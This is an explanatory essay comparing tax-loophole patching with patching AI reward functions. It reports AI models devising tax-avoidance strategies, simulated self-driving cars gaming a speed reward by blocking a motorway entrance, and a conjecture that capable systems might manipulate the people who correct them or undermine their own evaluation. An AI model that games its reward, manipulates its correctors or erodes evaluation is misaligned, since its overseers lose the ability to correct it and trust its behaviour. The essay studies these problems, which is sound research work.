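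Researchers gave two AI models from 2024 the relevant legal texts, a client's situation and a goal, and asked for a strategy. A tax expert judged that 11 of 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview worked fully, as did 7 of 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The task was easier than a real search, in which an adviser must first find the few provisions that matter among hundreds of thousands of pages.

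One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It gets around the restrictions on straddles that began in 1981, making it a nearest unblocked strategy for that patch. The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier trace of it. But TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026) quotes their later assessment that it is "probably a loser in court" and likely reportable to the IRS. A "fully working" strategy in this test is therefore one that a lawyer could argue from the texts supplied, which is less than a court would require.

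The researchers tested whether newer models, from 2025, could check strategies. They changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy would certainly fail. OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still called between 12 and 20 of them viable, meaning arguable enough to avoid penalties. With models that unreliable, a promoter would have needed an expert to sort the good ideas from the bad. No one appears to have published a repeat of these tests with 2026 models, which are much more capable, so the old scores probably understate what AI can now do.

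### Testing drafts before they become law

The same ability could help governments find gaps first. Blair-Stanek's group originally proposed software for this, called Shelter Check, in Tax Notes (2022). Judges' clerks would use it to check draft opinions, congressional staff to check bills, and the IRS to check regulations. It might have caught the 1990 rule on annuity trusts, which people could abuse more easily than its drafters recognised.

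In *Posting Through the Singularity*, Shapiro (2026) compares the idea to model checkers, programs that use logic to verify software. Microsoft began using one to find faults in device drivers before releasing them. A model checker needs a formal description of what it is checking, but tax law is written in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate it.

In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (2025), Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles searched for loopholes in a few tax rules on multinationals. Their program could create subsidiaries and license or transfer intellectual property among five countries. It generated many corporate structures with the same business in each country and ranked them by profit after tax. Under a neutral tax law, the profits would have been nearly equal, but they fell in sharp steps. The most profitable group relied on two Dutch provisions behind the "Dutch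 sandwich", the Dutch link in the Double Irish. The program found the pattern from the rules, but the researchers had chosen which rules to include with that scheme in mind. Finding an unknown scheme would require translating far more law into code.

Language models could do some of the work of translating statutes into formal rules. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a known inconsistency in the American tax code. The model detected it with only one of three prompting methods. The study concludes that language models should do the translation and leave the checking to logic software.

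The IRS uses AI mainly for other purposes. GAO reports that the agency uses it to help choose which returns to examine and to help rewrite old computer code. Blair-Stanek's group has shared all 36 strategies with IRS researchers but published only five, partly to avoid helping people design shelters. The IRS is also short of money. According to GAO, later laws rescinded or blocked about two-thirds of the $79.4 billion that Congress gave the IRS in 2022, some of which the agency had planned to spend on AI.

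### Learning from corrections

In SocioHack, each patch was one more rule for the model to satisfy. Some alignment researchers would rather have the system treat patches as examples of what its designers object to. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. After a few such patches, a person would conclude that the robot should not break vases at all. The researchers hope an AI system could draw the same kind of conclusion and eventually infer restrictions that nobody has written down. One danger is that it might learn to manipulate the people who correct it.

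Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested a more limited version. Their repaired reward has the same form as Arbital's patched criterion:

repaired reward = original reward + g.

The difference is that software learns the correction g from comparisons, so the designers do not have to describe what they want to forbid. In one simulation, the original reward was the average speed of traffic, and the self-driving cars learned to block a motorway entrance so that nobody could join and slow them down. An evaluator compares this behaviour with a reference, such as cars imitating human drivers, and says which is better. If the original reward already ranked the two correctly, the software is designed to leave it unchanged. Otherwise, the software mostly lowers the reward for the worse behaviour. The system then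 trains on the repaired reward, and the process repeats.

The method matched or beat every alternative in four simulations, which covered traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and a simple game about watering tomatoes. It usually needed fewer comparisons, and it always did better than the reference behaviour. A few corrections can therefore be enough to fix a reward, even one that produces very bad results.

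But the comparisons in these tests came from a formula for the true objective, with some random error added, not from people. In tax terms, the evaluator could usually tell which of two taxpayers had the higher economic income. A legislature that could do this would need proxies much less. The paper also proves that once the system's behaviour stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference. That proof assumes comparisons without errors, and the guarantee means little if the reference is poor. In the insulin simulation, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse again.

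### Why some gaps remain

Wang and Huang argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) that no amount of repair removes reward hacking completely. They assume that the quality of a task has more dimensions than the evaluation covers, and that the system has limited effort to divide among them. They prove that, under these assumptions, the system will put too little effort into the dimensions nobody evaluates.

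Suppose a system has 100 units of effort to divide between two equally important qualities, accuracy and clarity, and each improves with the square root of the effort it receives. The best split is 50 each. If the evaluation covers only accuracy and influences the system as much as the designers' real aims do, the split becomes 80 for accuracy and 20 for clarity, and total quality falls by about 5 percent. If the evaluation has nine times as much influence as the real aims, the split is 99 to 1 and the loss is 23 percent.

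The problem grows when a system can use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact. Ten tools require up to 55 checks, one for each tool and one for each pair, and 100 tools require up to 5,050. If the designers can run five checks per tool, coverage falls from 91 to 10 percent.

Wang and Huang compare this to the "whack-a-mole" of financial regulation. But much of their conclusion follows directly from their main assumption, that evaluation is incomplete. The proof shows that some distortion always remains, but not that it is large. The unchecked qualities may be trivial, and in the example a patch that added clarity to the evaluation would remove the whole loss. Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would start to undermine the evaluation itself.

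### Tax patches and reward patches

Human avoiders pay fees, tie up money and risk prison, and they respond to how closely the authorities seem to be watching. In Bloomberg Government's *A High-Tech Traffic Cop at the IRS Can Catch Tax Shelter Abusers* (2026), a former IRS commissioner writes that heavy advertising by promoters is a sign that people think the agency has stopped looking. A model in training faces no such deterrents unless its designers build them into its score. Section 469 worked partly because few dentists would spend ten hours a week on a second business, but a model can write another plan with very little computation.

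This difference matters less when a person uses an AI system to plan her taxes. The system makes it cheaper to design a scheme, but she still has to hold the asset, sign the return and pay the penalty if the scheme fails. Patches that rely on these requirements should keep working. Patches that rely on the expense of legal drafting, such as the disclosure hallmark for standardised products, are more vulnerable.

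Under the economic substance doctrine, courts can also reject a tax scheme afterwards because of its purpose. SocioHack had no such review, so a plan could succeed by satisfying the wording of the patches. It therefore probably understates how well patching works when someone reviews the results. Designers can add such a review, as the comparisons in the reward repair study do. But training adjusts the model to whatever the reviewers approve, so their mistakes become new loopholes.

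A machine can also search for loopholes much faster than a legislature can act. SocioHack wrote its patches between training rounds, whereas the IRS took over two years to list one kind of annuity trust. Designers who control the training can pause it until they have a good patch, but Congress cannot stop taxpayers and their advisers from searching while it debates a bill.

Designers' largest advantage over legislatures is that they can retrain the optimizer, while Congress has to accept that people want to pay less tax. Designers can also examine every plan the optimizer produces and go back to an earlier version. But retraining helps only if they also correct the reward. In three of the SocioHack simulations, the researchers discarded what the model had learned after every third step. It still rediscovered 67 percent of the historical patches, compared with 70 percent without the resets,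 because the same scoring system led it back to the same gaps.
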